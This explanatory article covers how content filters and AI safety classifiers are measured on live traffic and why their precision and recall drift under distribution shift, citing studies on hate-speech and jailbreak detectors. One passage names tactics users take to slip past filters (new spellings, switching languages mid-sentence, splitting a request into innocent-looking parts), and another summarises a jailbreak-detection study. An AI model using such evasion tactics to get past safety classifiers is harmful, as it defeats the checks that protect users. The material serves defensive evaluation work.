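# Content classifiers on changing real-world traffic: how far test results carry over, and why filters need periodic re-evaluation

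## How is a content filter measured on real traffic?

A content classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a stated policy. Social media platforms run classifiers on the posts and images people upload. AI companies run them on the messages people send to chat systems, and often on the replies. A classifier becomes a filter when the operator adds a threshold, the score above which an item is flagged, and an action to take on flagged items. Operators measure a filter by testing it on a sample of its traffic (the messages, conversations or images it receives) from a particular week or month. Because traffic keeps changing, the test results may become inaccurate even if nobody changes the filter.

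### From score to action

The developers' guide to OpenAI's moderation models, a free service that other companies can build into their products, uses a single frame from a war film as an example. The classifier gives the frame a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, and the violence score is above 0.8. The output also has a yes-or-no field, "flagged", for a first-pass decision. Whether the frame breaks a rule depends on the service, since a film archive would allow it but a children's game might not. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. The possible responses it lists include filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer and intervening with the account that submitted it. OpenAI also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

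The simplest filter blocks everything that scores above a single threshold, but others sort items more finely. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial risk-control system in which a second model re-examines whatever a coarser first model has caught. Items that the second model scores as clearly bad get a stricter measure, those it scores as clearly good are released, and the rest stay under the original restriction. The cutoffs are deliberately conservative, and only about 10% of what the first model catches is automatically escalated.

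A product can also have filters at more than one point. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the text and images that go into the generator, then the finished picture before the user sees it. On social media, the natural place to filter is at upload. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe how platforms screen uploads for child sexual abuse material with two complementary tools. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have identified and verified. A classifier handles images that nobody has seen before, and it can only estimate whether they are abuse material.

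### Four outcomes and the figures that come from them

An evaluator checks the estimates by comparing them with reference labels. A reference label is the verdict that the evaluation treats as correct, and it comes from a human reviewer or a stronger model. An item that breaks the policy is called a violation, or a positive. Each item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is a violation and whether the filter flagged it. The counts below are for an invented filter that receives 1,000,000 items in a week.

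| | Violations | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true positives) | 1,200 (false positives) | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 997,800 (true negatives) | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table, and some take much more work to find than others.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example | What the operator needs |
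|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the filter flags | 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2% | The filter's own logs |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are violations | 800 / 2,000 = 40% | Review of flagged items |
| Recall | Share of violations that the filter flags | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | A search through unflagged items as well |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the filter flags | 1,200 / 999,000 = 0.12% | Review of flagged items, to a close approximation |
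| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that consists of violations | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% | A search through unflagged items as well |

Changing the threshold usually trades precision against recall. Suppose the operator raises it, and the filter now flags 900 items, of which 600 are violations. Precision rises from 40% to 67%, and recall falls from 80% to 60%. Which setting is better depends on what happens to flagged items. An operator who sends them to human reviewers can tolerate low precision as long as the reviewers keep up, but one who deletes them automatically usually cannot. Rodriguez and colleagues say one reason to publish such figures is that organisations use them to decide where to set the threshold and when to involve a person.

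The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all items that the filter gets right, because it is close to useless here. The example filter is right about 998,600 items in a million, an accuracy of 99.86%. A filter that never flags anything is wrong only about the 1,000 violations, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.9%. When nearly everything is harmless, accuracy depends almost entirely on the true negatives and barely reflects the other three numbers, which are the ones that matter.

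Platforms often measure prevalence by counting views, while the table above counts items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence for Pinterest as the fraction of users' views on a given day that went to violating content. Meta also counts views, and illustrates its measure with a range of 18 to 20 views in every 10,000 for adult nudity and sexual activity. A post that a million people see counts a million times as much in these figures as a post that one person sees. Because people can view only what the platform has left up, a view-based figure mostly reflects what got past the filters. It can differ greatly from the share of violations in the traffic that reaches the filters, which is what prevalence means in the table.

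### What the operator can see

The flag rate is available immediately, since the filter's software counts what it flags, and the operator can check it on a dashboard every hour. On its own, it shows very little about the filter's accuracy. The example filter would have the same flag rate of 0.2% if only 200 of its 2,000 flagged items were violations. But when violations are rare, the false-positive rate cannot be noticeably higher than the flag rate, because there cannot be more false positives than flags.

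To measure precision, someone has to review what the filter flagged. A reviewer who draws 200 flagged items at random from the example will find about 80 violations, enough for a rough estimate after a day or so of work. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, says that platforms typically report precision and get it from an expert audit of a random sample of enforcement decisions. The same audit gives a good approximation of the false-positive rate. The operator divides the estimated number of false positives by total traffic, which is almost the same as the harmless traffic.

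Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed violations are among the items the filter let through. In the example, 200 of those 998,000 items are violations, so a reviewer who read 5,000 unflagged items at random would expect to find about one. Users report some missed violations, but these may not resemble the rest.

An audit of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions as an open data stream, used both kinds of sample. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) first checked by hand 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, which gives a precision of 0.837. This sample could not measure recall because it contained only posts the service had caught, so they also annotated 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network. In the random sample, they judged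 about 4.5 times as many posts harmful as the service had, which gives a recall of 0.222, so the precision figure alone would have made the system look better than it was.

Both Bluesky figures measure software and people together. The typical pornographic post got its label within about seven seconds, while the median delay for the label "rude" was 8.4 days, which the researchers take as a sign of human involvement. The figures also depend on the reference labels, which the paper's co-authors supplied. If they read Bluesky's rules more strictly than its moderators do, some of the apparent misses are disagreements about the rules.

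Agarwal and colleagues point out that when a platform evaluates its own system, the people measuring quality share that system's rulebook, training and tools, so they can repeat its misreading of the policy without noticing. They define a correct decision as one that matches the platform's own fixed standard and do not claim that the standard itself is right. Precision and recall figures from any evaluation likewise measure agreement with a chosen standard, which may itself be wrong.

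### Offline and online tests

Because violations are rare in real traffic, evaluators can collect them in advance for an offline test. In this test, they run the classifier on a fixed set of items that already have reference labels. They can include as many violations as they have, which makes recall easy to measure. They can also compare two classifiers on the same items or repeat the test after every change to the model.

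OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a test of this sort for the classifier named in its title. OpenAI gives the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, a single number that summarises precision across all levels of recall, with 1 as the perfect score. The classifier scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these evaluations on datasets available when it released the model in September 2024, and the public datasets it used for comparison include two from 2018. The document dates from June 2026, when the results were about twenty months old, and OpenAI notes in it that the evaluations do not cover more recent datasets.

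The make-up of a test set also affects the figures. If the invented filter were tested offline on 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless items, and flagged each kind at the same rate as on live traffic, it would flag 800 of the violations and one or two of the harmless items. Its precision would be above 99%, compared with 40% on live traffic. Recall doesn't depend on this mix, but it does depend on which violations the evaluators collected. For the image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material, Rodriguez and colleagues cite recall of about 61% on violating images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A single overall recall figure would depend on how many images of each group the test set contained. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the gap has consequences for real children if the test set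 is "true to life", but an offline test cannot establish whether it is.

In an online test, the classifier runs on live traffic, and reviewers label a sample of the content it flagged and, if resources allow, a sample of what it did not. The classifier is therefore tested on the real mix of content, at least for the duration of the test. In the model card for the child-safety classifier, OpenAI (2026) puts offline and online evaluations in separate sections and adds a section on how to understand precision online.

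In shadow deployment, a filter runs on live traffic and the operator records its decisions without acting on them, so an untested filter doesn't affect users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report testing a two-stage filter for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage, which takes little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. About one in a hundred of the items the first stage passed on would have led to a refusal, so a flag rate is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it refers to.

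Anthropic's previous published figure came from a different sort of test, run on a fixed sample of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the earlier version of the filter, reports that refusals increased by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues present their 0.05% as an improvement on that figure, and much of the difference may well be a real improvement. But the filter, the traffic and the unit of counting (conversations in the earlier test, queries in the later one) all changed between the two measurements, and the two percentages alone don't show how much each change contributed.

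Shadow deployment is good at exposing mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from a neighbouring field, an automatic checker for an AI agent's output. The checker had shown no false positives in its offline test, but that test contained only four harmless cases. One of the checker's rules treated repeated boilerplate text as a sign of fabricated content. On the first day in shadow mode, this rule fired on a star-rating field shared by about ten legitimate sources. The error would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it before the checker had any power to act. The checker did not fire in the next 26 days. This is reassuring about false alarms but doesn't measure recall, because a checker that missed everything would also never have fired.

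Traffic in a shadow test also differs slightly from traffic under enforcement. When a filter blocks a message, the user may reword it and try again. A shadow test blocks nothing, so it doesn't include these second attempts.

Even the best online test covers only a limited part of the traffic. Agarwal and colleagues confine each of their calculations to a "declared slice", defined by the time period, policy, model version, country, language, part of the product and way decisions are enforced. They warn that a result from one slice does not carry over to another. Operators still have to generalise, at least from one period to the next, because they use figures from past traffic to make decisions about future traffic. The next sample may give a different figure because the content has changed, which is called distribution shift, or merely because chance put different items in front of the reviewers.

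## Why can an unchanged filter perform differently from one day to the next?

An unchanged filter gives the same item the same verdict on Monday and Tuesday. Its precision and recall can still differ between the two days because they are calculated over each day's traffic, which contains different items.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe traffic by its joint distribution, which gives the share of items with each combination of content and correct label. Call the content x and the label y, where y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. There are two ways to break the joint distribution into factors:

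P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In the first line, P(x) is how often each kind of content arrives, and P(y | x) is the chance that content of that kind is a violation. In the second, P(y) is the prevalence of violations, and P(x | y) describes what violations and harmless items look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference in the joint distribution between a classifier's training data and the data it meets later. In each of the paper's three main types of shift, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

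| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | In an election week, a chat service receives far more political argument, under the same rules |
| Prevalence shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Scammers of every sort double their output, and scams and ordinary messages look as they did before |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | A platform bans advertisements for a product it used to allow |

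The names in the table are not fully settled. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote a definition from that paper that mentions only a difference in the input distribution. Later writers stated explicitly that P(y | x) stays the same, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found a published definition that requires it to change. Prevalence shift is also called prior probability shift, label shift and target shift.

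Real events often mix the types. Suppose a war breaks out. A video platform receives much more footage of wounded people, which is covariate shift. A larger share of uploads glorifies killing, so prevalence rises too. After a few days the platform decides to allow graphic footage that has news value, so some videos that were violations no longer are, which is concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases where both factors change, but set them aside because they consider them rarer than the others and impossibly hard to solve. It seems doubtful that such cases are rarer in content moderation. Even artificial tests tend to mix the types. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, simulated shifts by following harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, and points out that this changes both the share of violations and the wording.

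The types can also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the usual definition of covariate shift leaves open whether the share of violations also changes, so some changes count as both covariate shift and prevalence shift. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to distinguish the two from data alone.

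The distinction matters because the same observation can support two different conclusions. The invented filter in the previous section flagged 2,000 items per million, of which 800 were violations. Suppose it flags 3,000 per million the following week. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes two assumptions researchers make when they use a ready-made classifier to estimate how common something is, such as toxic comments on Reddit or YouTube.

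One assumption is that the calibration curve is stable, meaning that an item with a given score is as likely to be a violation as before. For the filter's yes-or-no verdict, this means that 40% of flagged items are still violations, and the million items contain about 1,400 violations, up from 1,000. The other assumption is that the spread of scores stays the same among violations and among harmless items. Recall then stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 0.12%, so 3,000 flags correspond to about 2,250 violations, and precision rises to 60%. Covariate shift fits the first assumption and prevalence shift the second. The flag rate is the same either way, so the operator has to get some of the new items labelled to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

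### How prevalence changes precision

Prevalence shift has the simplest arithmetic. Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, and suppose N items arrive. Then πN of them are violations, and the filter flags a share r of these, which makes πrN correct flags. The other (1 − π)N items are harmless, and the filter flags a share f of them, which makes (1 − π)fN false positives. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags. N cancels out, leaving

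precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows how a hypothetical filter would perform on a million items at three levels of prevalence. The filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand.

| Prevalence | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 1.00% | 90% |
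| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 0.12% | 15% |

When prevalence falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, precision drops from about 47% to about 15%, even though the classifier is unchanged and still catches nine violations in ten. The number of false positives hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic was already harmless. Reviewers get the same thousand or so harmless items with fewer violations among them, so the filter looks broken to them. If the operator responds by raising the threshold, recall will fall, although it had been unaffected by the change in prevalence.

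Improving recall would not help much here either. Even if the filter caught every violation, precision at 1 in 5,000 would be under 17%. To get back to 47%, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to a fifth of its old value. Axelsson makes the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Because break-ins are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the software's performance, and the rate needed for most alarms to be real may be too low to achieve.

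Prevalence also affects what a score means. Suppose that, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, half of the items scoring 0.8 are violations. If prevalence falls to 1 in 5,000, there are a fifth as many violations at that score and the same number of harmless items, so only about one item in six is a violation. The best threshold may therefore change too. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey notes that a change in prevalence is easy to correct for when its size is known, since the new figure replaces the old one in the calculation. However, filter operators seldom know the new prevalence.

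### Why recall and the false-positive rate move too

The calculations so far held r and f constant. On real traffic they also change, because each is an average over different kinds of content, weighted by how common each kind is.

Suppose a filter for threats has a recall of 0.95 on threats in plain words and 0.40 on threats in coded slang. If 90% of threats are plain and 10% coded, overall recall is

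0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

If the mix changes to half and half, it is

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.675

An unchanged classifier is still as good at each kind of threat as it was before, but it may be better at some kinds than others, so its overall performance can change when the mix of traffic changes. OpenAI's child-safety classifier, for example, has a racial gap in recall.

How the mix changed determines what the operator sees. Assume a million items, a false-positive rate of 0.001 and, at first, 900 plain threats and 100 coded ones. The filter flags 1,894 items with a precision of 47%, and misses 105 threats. Now suppose that 400 of the people making plain threats switch to slang, leaving 500 threats of each kind. Missed threats roughly triple, to 325. The flag rate falls by about 12%, which the operator could easily mistake for a drop in the number of threats.

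Suppose instead that nobody switches, but 800 newcomers who use the slang arrive. There are now 900 threats of each kind, and overall recall is again 0.675. The filter flags more items than before, about 2,213, and its precision rises to 55% because it catches some of the newcomers' threats while the number of false positives stays the same. But it misses 585 threats, and an operator who tracked only precision would think the filter had improved.

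The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of messages. Suppose 99% of harmless messages are everyday chat, of which the filter wrongly flags 1 in 2,000, and 1% are horror fiction, of which it wrongly flags 1 in 20. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.001, and half of it comes from the fiction. If fiction grows to 3% of harmless messages, the rate roughly doubles. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 0.90, precision then falls from 47% to 31%.

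Storkey calls this mixture component shift. The data come from several sources, each with stable characteristics, but the proportions of the sources change. He suggests that the broader family, source component shift, may be the most common form of dataset shift. When the right label for each item stays the same, a changing mix counts as covariate shift in the table above. It is not pure prevalence shift, even if prevalence also changes, because the characteristics of the violations as a group have changed.

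### Are the two rates fixed properties of a classifier?

Many people learn that precision depends on prevalence, while recall and the false-positive rate are fixed properties of the test. This idea is widespread in medicine, where recall is called sensitivity and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance". Its worked example holds them at 98% and 16% while prevalence varies. The article notes in parentheses that they can vary in practice with the study design and population, but leaves this as an advanced topic.

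In 2005, machine-learning researchers debated whether ROC graphs, which plot a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate, stay the same when the proportions of the classes change. *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (Webb and Ting, 2005) argued that it is unreasonable to expect stable rates if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary separately, or if the label depends causally on the attributes that the classifier reads.

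Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, consider this overstated. They argue that the rates should hold when the class causes the attributes, as when an infection causes symptoms. As an epidemic spreads, more patients have a fever and a cough, but an infected patient looks the same as before, "barring a mutation of the organism", so the share of infected patients that a symptom check catches should not change. They accept that the rates are unlikely to survive a change in class proportions when the attributes determine the label. They also acknowledge a problem with one of their own examples, mobile-phone fraud detection. Fraudsters and legitimate customers each include several groups with different habits, so if fraud grows because one of those groups grows, both rates may change.

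In content moderation, cause can run in either direction between a message and its label. A scammer decides to defraud people before writing the message, and that purpose shapes it, much as an infection produces symptoms. With harassment, it is more accurate to say that the wording and context determine the label, since a reviewer reads the exchange and applies a rule. The phone-fraud problem affects both cases. Scams, for example, come in many kinds, which are unlikely to all grow at the same pace.

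Borderline cases can also make a filter's performance vary, even when there is only one kind of violation. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a simulation of a disease that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale, as they define diabetes by blood glucose, and a test that measures the scale with some error. Most of the test's errors involve people whose true value is close to the cut-off. The simulation moved the whole population up or down the scale, which changed prevalence from about 2% to about 50% in the paper's illustrations. As prevalence rose, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, and each varied by around 30% over the range. Rudeness and harassment also lie on a continuous scale, and the policy sets a cut-off somewhere along it. If the analogy holds, the filter's recall and false-positive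 rate should both rise on a day when everyone is angrier.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example that resembles many offline tests. A doctor finds two evaluations of the same test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other tested the general population, and found 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first evaluation, but 50% based on the second. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so correcting for prevalence is not enough. A test set of blatant violations and plainly innocent messages would overstate a content classifier's accuracy in the same way.

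The effect is less uniform in real medical tests than in the simulation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. The rates therefore do not always change by a large amount.

A filter's error rates on violations and on harmless items stay fixed if the mix of content within each group stays the same, or if the filter makes errors equally often on every kind of content. The policy and the software must also stay the same. The first condition holds by design when an evaluator draws violations and harmless items at random from the same two pools and varies only how many of each to include. It nearly holds when a scam operation sends more of its usual messages to a filter that receives few other scams. It is much less likely to hold over a month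 of general traffic. It is more accurate to say that rates are roughly stable within a narrow kind of content, such as plain-worded threats in English. An operator can use those rates to recalculate the overall figure when the mix changes, but they don't help with kinds of content that nobody has measured yet.

### What changes the traffic, and which figure moves first

Different causes change different figures first. Recall is the hardest figure to measure, so a cause that affects only recall can go unnoticed for a long time. The examples below start from the filter with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

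**Weekday and seasonal cycles.** Storkey observes that traffic on a university's network varies with the time of year because different groups of students are present. Traffic to a homework assistant would vary in a similar way. These cycles can change prevalence even when violators behave as before. If office workers stop using a service at the weekend and harmless traffic halves, while automated spam continues at its weekday rate, prevalence almost doubles. The flag rate rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, and precision rises from 47% to 64%. Both return to their earlier levels on Monday, so a test on weekend traffic would overstate precision for the week as a whole.

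**News events.** After a terrorist attack, a platform fills up with news reports, eyewitness accounts and expressions of grief. Most of this is allowed, but much of it uses the same words as real threats, so the false-positive rate rises first. The operator sees the flag rate jump within hours, then sees precision fall once reviewers check the flagged items. But supporters of the attackers may also be posting, and if the filter recognises their posts, precision could hold steady or even rise. The operator therefore can't tell from the flag rate alone whether precision has fallen.

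**New languages, customers and products.** When a service opens in a country whose language the classifier handles badly, recall is likely to fall first. The flag rate may barely change, or may dip, because the filter misses the new violations. The operator can get an early warning by tracking the mix of languages in the traffic, which doesn't require judging any items. By contrast, on a moderation service shared by many companies, a new customer such as a medical forum or a publisher of crime novels would probably raise the false-positive rate first. A new product may also change the form of the input, for instance from single messages to whole conversations. This resembles what Storkey calls domain shift, in which the method of measurement or description changes, as when a camera moves from a well-lit room to a dark one. Every item changes at once, so the flag rate is likely to jump on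 launch day.

**A few accounts can send a large share of the items.** Precision and recall are calculated over items, so one busy account can affect them more than thousands of others. Suppose a filter is catching 900 out of 1,000 violations, and one account then sends 1,000 more that are nearly identical. If the filter catches the new ones, recall rises to 95% and the flag rate jumps. If it misses them, recall falls to 45% and the number of flags does not change. If the account instead sent 1,000 copies of a harmless newsletter that the filter wrongly flagged, precision would fall from 47% to 31%. These figures return to normal when the account stops sending.

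**Users adapt to the filter.** People whose messages are blocked try new spellings, switch languages in mid-sentence or split a request into innocent-looking parts. This is the mutation in Fawcett and Flach's epidemic, because violations no longer look the way they did. Recall falls first, and it falls even within a single kind of content, so recalculating the mix will not reveal the drop. The flag rate is also a poor guide to recall. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) explain in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm which slips past a classifier arrives as passed traffic and leaves the count of blocked items unchanged. If the people who adapt were being caught before, the flag rate falls, which looks like a reduction in abuse. Precision may fall a little because fewer of the flags are now correct, but the flagged queue doesn't show where the violations went.

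**A policy edit** changes the correct labels but not the filter's verdicts, so the flag rate stays the same. Suppose a stricter policy turns 500 previously harmless items per million into violations, and the filter was already flagging 100 of them by mistake. Those 100 false positives become correct flags, so precision rises from 47% to 53%, while recall falls from 90% to 67%. The change appears first in precision, as soon as reviewers start applying the new rule to flagged items. Sandoval and Topcu tested a real addition to a policy, a clause that makes it a violation for an AI assistant to agree to a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that were not trained on the clause had recall about twelve points lower on it than on the rules they had learned. The meaning of content can also change without a policy edit, for example when a harmless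 emoji becomes a code for selling drugs. The operator's records don't show when this kind of concept shift happened, and measured precision won't reveal it if reviewers don't know the code.

**A new underlying model.** Some classifiers read a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) says that such systems assume an updated model will produce nearly the same embedding for the same text. If it doesn't, a message can get a different verdict even though the classifier hasn't changed. One change the paper considers is a rotation of all the embeddings. Texts keep their positions relative to one another, so the new model may represent them just as well as the old one, but the classifier's dividing line is now in the wrong place. The first sign would usually be a rise or fall in the flag rate at the hour of the update.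 The classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning, since Leong cites evidence that it can stay high while accuracy collapses.

Other filters read a chat model's replies, which also change when a new model is introduced. Suppose the new model refuses harmful requests more reliably, and violating replies fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The flag rate drops from 0.19% to 0.12%, and reviewers later find that precision has fallen from 47% to 15% because there are fewer violations for the filter to catch.

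## How much accuracy have classifiers lost in tests on later or different data?

Published results on how content classifiers perform as they age are mixed, although researchers generally expect them to get worse. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on hateful vocabulary over more than a century, describes earlier studies as consistently finding "sharp performance drops" on data far in time from a classifier's training data. The published tests use three designs. Some researchers train a classifier on data from one period and test it on data from another. Others test it on a different source, such as another website, and often on a different period too. A third group alters the data. Only the first design comes close to isolating the effect of time, and even its results may have other explanations.

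The studies also use different metrics. Many report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Others report average precision, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 and average precision usually fall when violations become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

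### Testing on a different period

The clearest decline over time involves jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a chat model ignore its safety training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a month of labelled prompts from early 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end, averaged over 28-day windows. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 99.7% when retrained weekly.

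The harmless prompts in this test were real, but Piet and colleagues reconstructed most of the jailbreak traffic from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing support, and attached a harmful request to each. The resulting 3,000 prompts came from only 76 templates, so a few templates that the detector failed to recognise could account for much of the decline.

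The Persian dataset *ParsHate* shows why such tests need a control. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) built it by labelling 1,000 tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. They tested a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on other tweets from 2020 to early 2023, so most of the test tweets were older than the training tweets. They also trained a second Llama 3 model on *ParsHate* tweets from all ten years and tested GPT-5 with no extra training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of the years.

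| Year of test tweets | Llama 3 trained on 2020–23 | Llama 3 trained on all years | GPT-5, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 58 | 64 | 60 |
| 2016 | 74 | 75 | 64 |
| 2019 | 85 | 88 | 76 |
| 2022 | 88 | 90 | 91 |

The first model scored 30 points lower on tweets from 2013 than on tweets from 2022. Most of that difference must come from something about the early tweets other than the time gap, because the all-years model was trained on tweets from 2013 and still scored 26 points lower on that year. Hate was less common in the early tweets, and their vocabulary was more varied. The all-years model's advantage over the first model is a better estimate of the time gap's effect. That advantage was between 2 and 12 points on tweets from 2013 to 2017, and some of it may have another cause, because the all-years model was trained on labels from the same annotators who labeled the test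 data.

Changes in how common hateful posts were probably explain much of another reported decline. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and moderation tools on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. Most of the models got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words, such as "gammon" as a food rather than a political insult. However, all the known training cutoffs were in 2021 or later, so the 2017 posts were no closer to those models' training periods than the later posts were.

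The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from lower prevalence. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. Its scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only 29% of the 2022 posts. Given those shares, GPT-4o's recall works out at about 0.81 in both years, while its false-positive rate rises from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, the fall in prevalence alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.64, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the reported loss.

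Recall hardly changed in one recent test. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, DistilRoBERTa, on reader comments from news sites in the Civil Comments dataset. They set the threshold to reach a recall of at least 0.85 on comments from the same period as the training data. On 6,500 comments from 2017, at most about two years later, recall was 0.845, even though the share of identity attacks was about three percentage points higher. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, but this could reflect either slightly worse recall or a larger share of toxic comments in the test.

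*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) criticises earlier work for staying within a single dataset or language. It describes a 2020 study of Italian hate speech about immigrants, which compared training on a moving window of data with training on a steadily growing collection. Xin and colleagues cite WILDS, a general machine-learning benchmark of real-world shifts from 2021, as evidence that models can do well on familiar data and much worse elsewhere. Wild-Time, a general benchmark from 2022, focused on change over time, but its text tasks involved sorting news headlines and research papers by subject. *ParsHate* and *JailbreaksOverTime* have since examined change over time in moderation.

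### Testing on a different source

The losses are often larger when the test data come from a different source. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. They ran publicly available hate-speech classifiers on three kinds of data. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of test sentences that each target a known difficulty), 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

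Part of this gap arises because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, a much smaller share than academic datasets usually contain. The drop from 40% to 9.4% therefore does not measure how much worse the classifiers were at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

Tonneau and colleagues found differences in content that would cause errors at any prevalence. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for most of the languages and countries. Classifiers did better where the groups targeted in real tweets more closely matched those in the research data (correlation 0.76). The average precision of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, fell from 59% to 10% in English but only from 40% to 38% in French. These comparisons are uncertain because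 each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets.

Xin and colleagues trained a second DistilRoBERTa classifier on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments and again set the threshold for a recall of 0.85. They then ran a harsher test using DynaHate, whose contributors write examples intended to fool a classifier. Recall fell to 0.71 and accuracy was 0.56. The reported figures imply that the classifier flagged about 63% of the harmless examples, and that about 55% of all the test examples were toxic, so flagging everything would have been almost as accurate.

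Some studies report poor performance on a new source without measuring how much accuracy was lost. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested existing tools on fan communities for otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Perspective had an F1 of 0.45 on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and 0.30 on Reddit posts, even with thresholds chosen to maximise F1 on those same posts. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.18 and 0.09. The paper gives no comparable result on more familiar data, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from the change of source.

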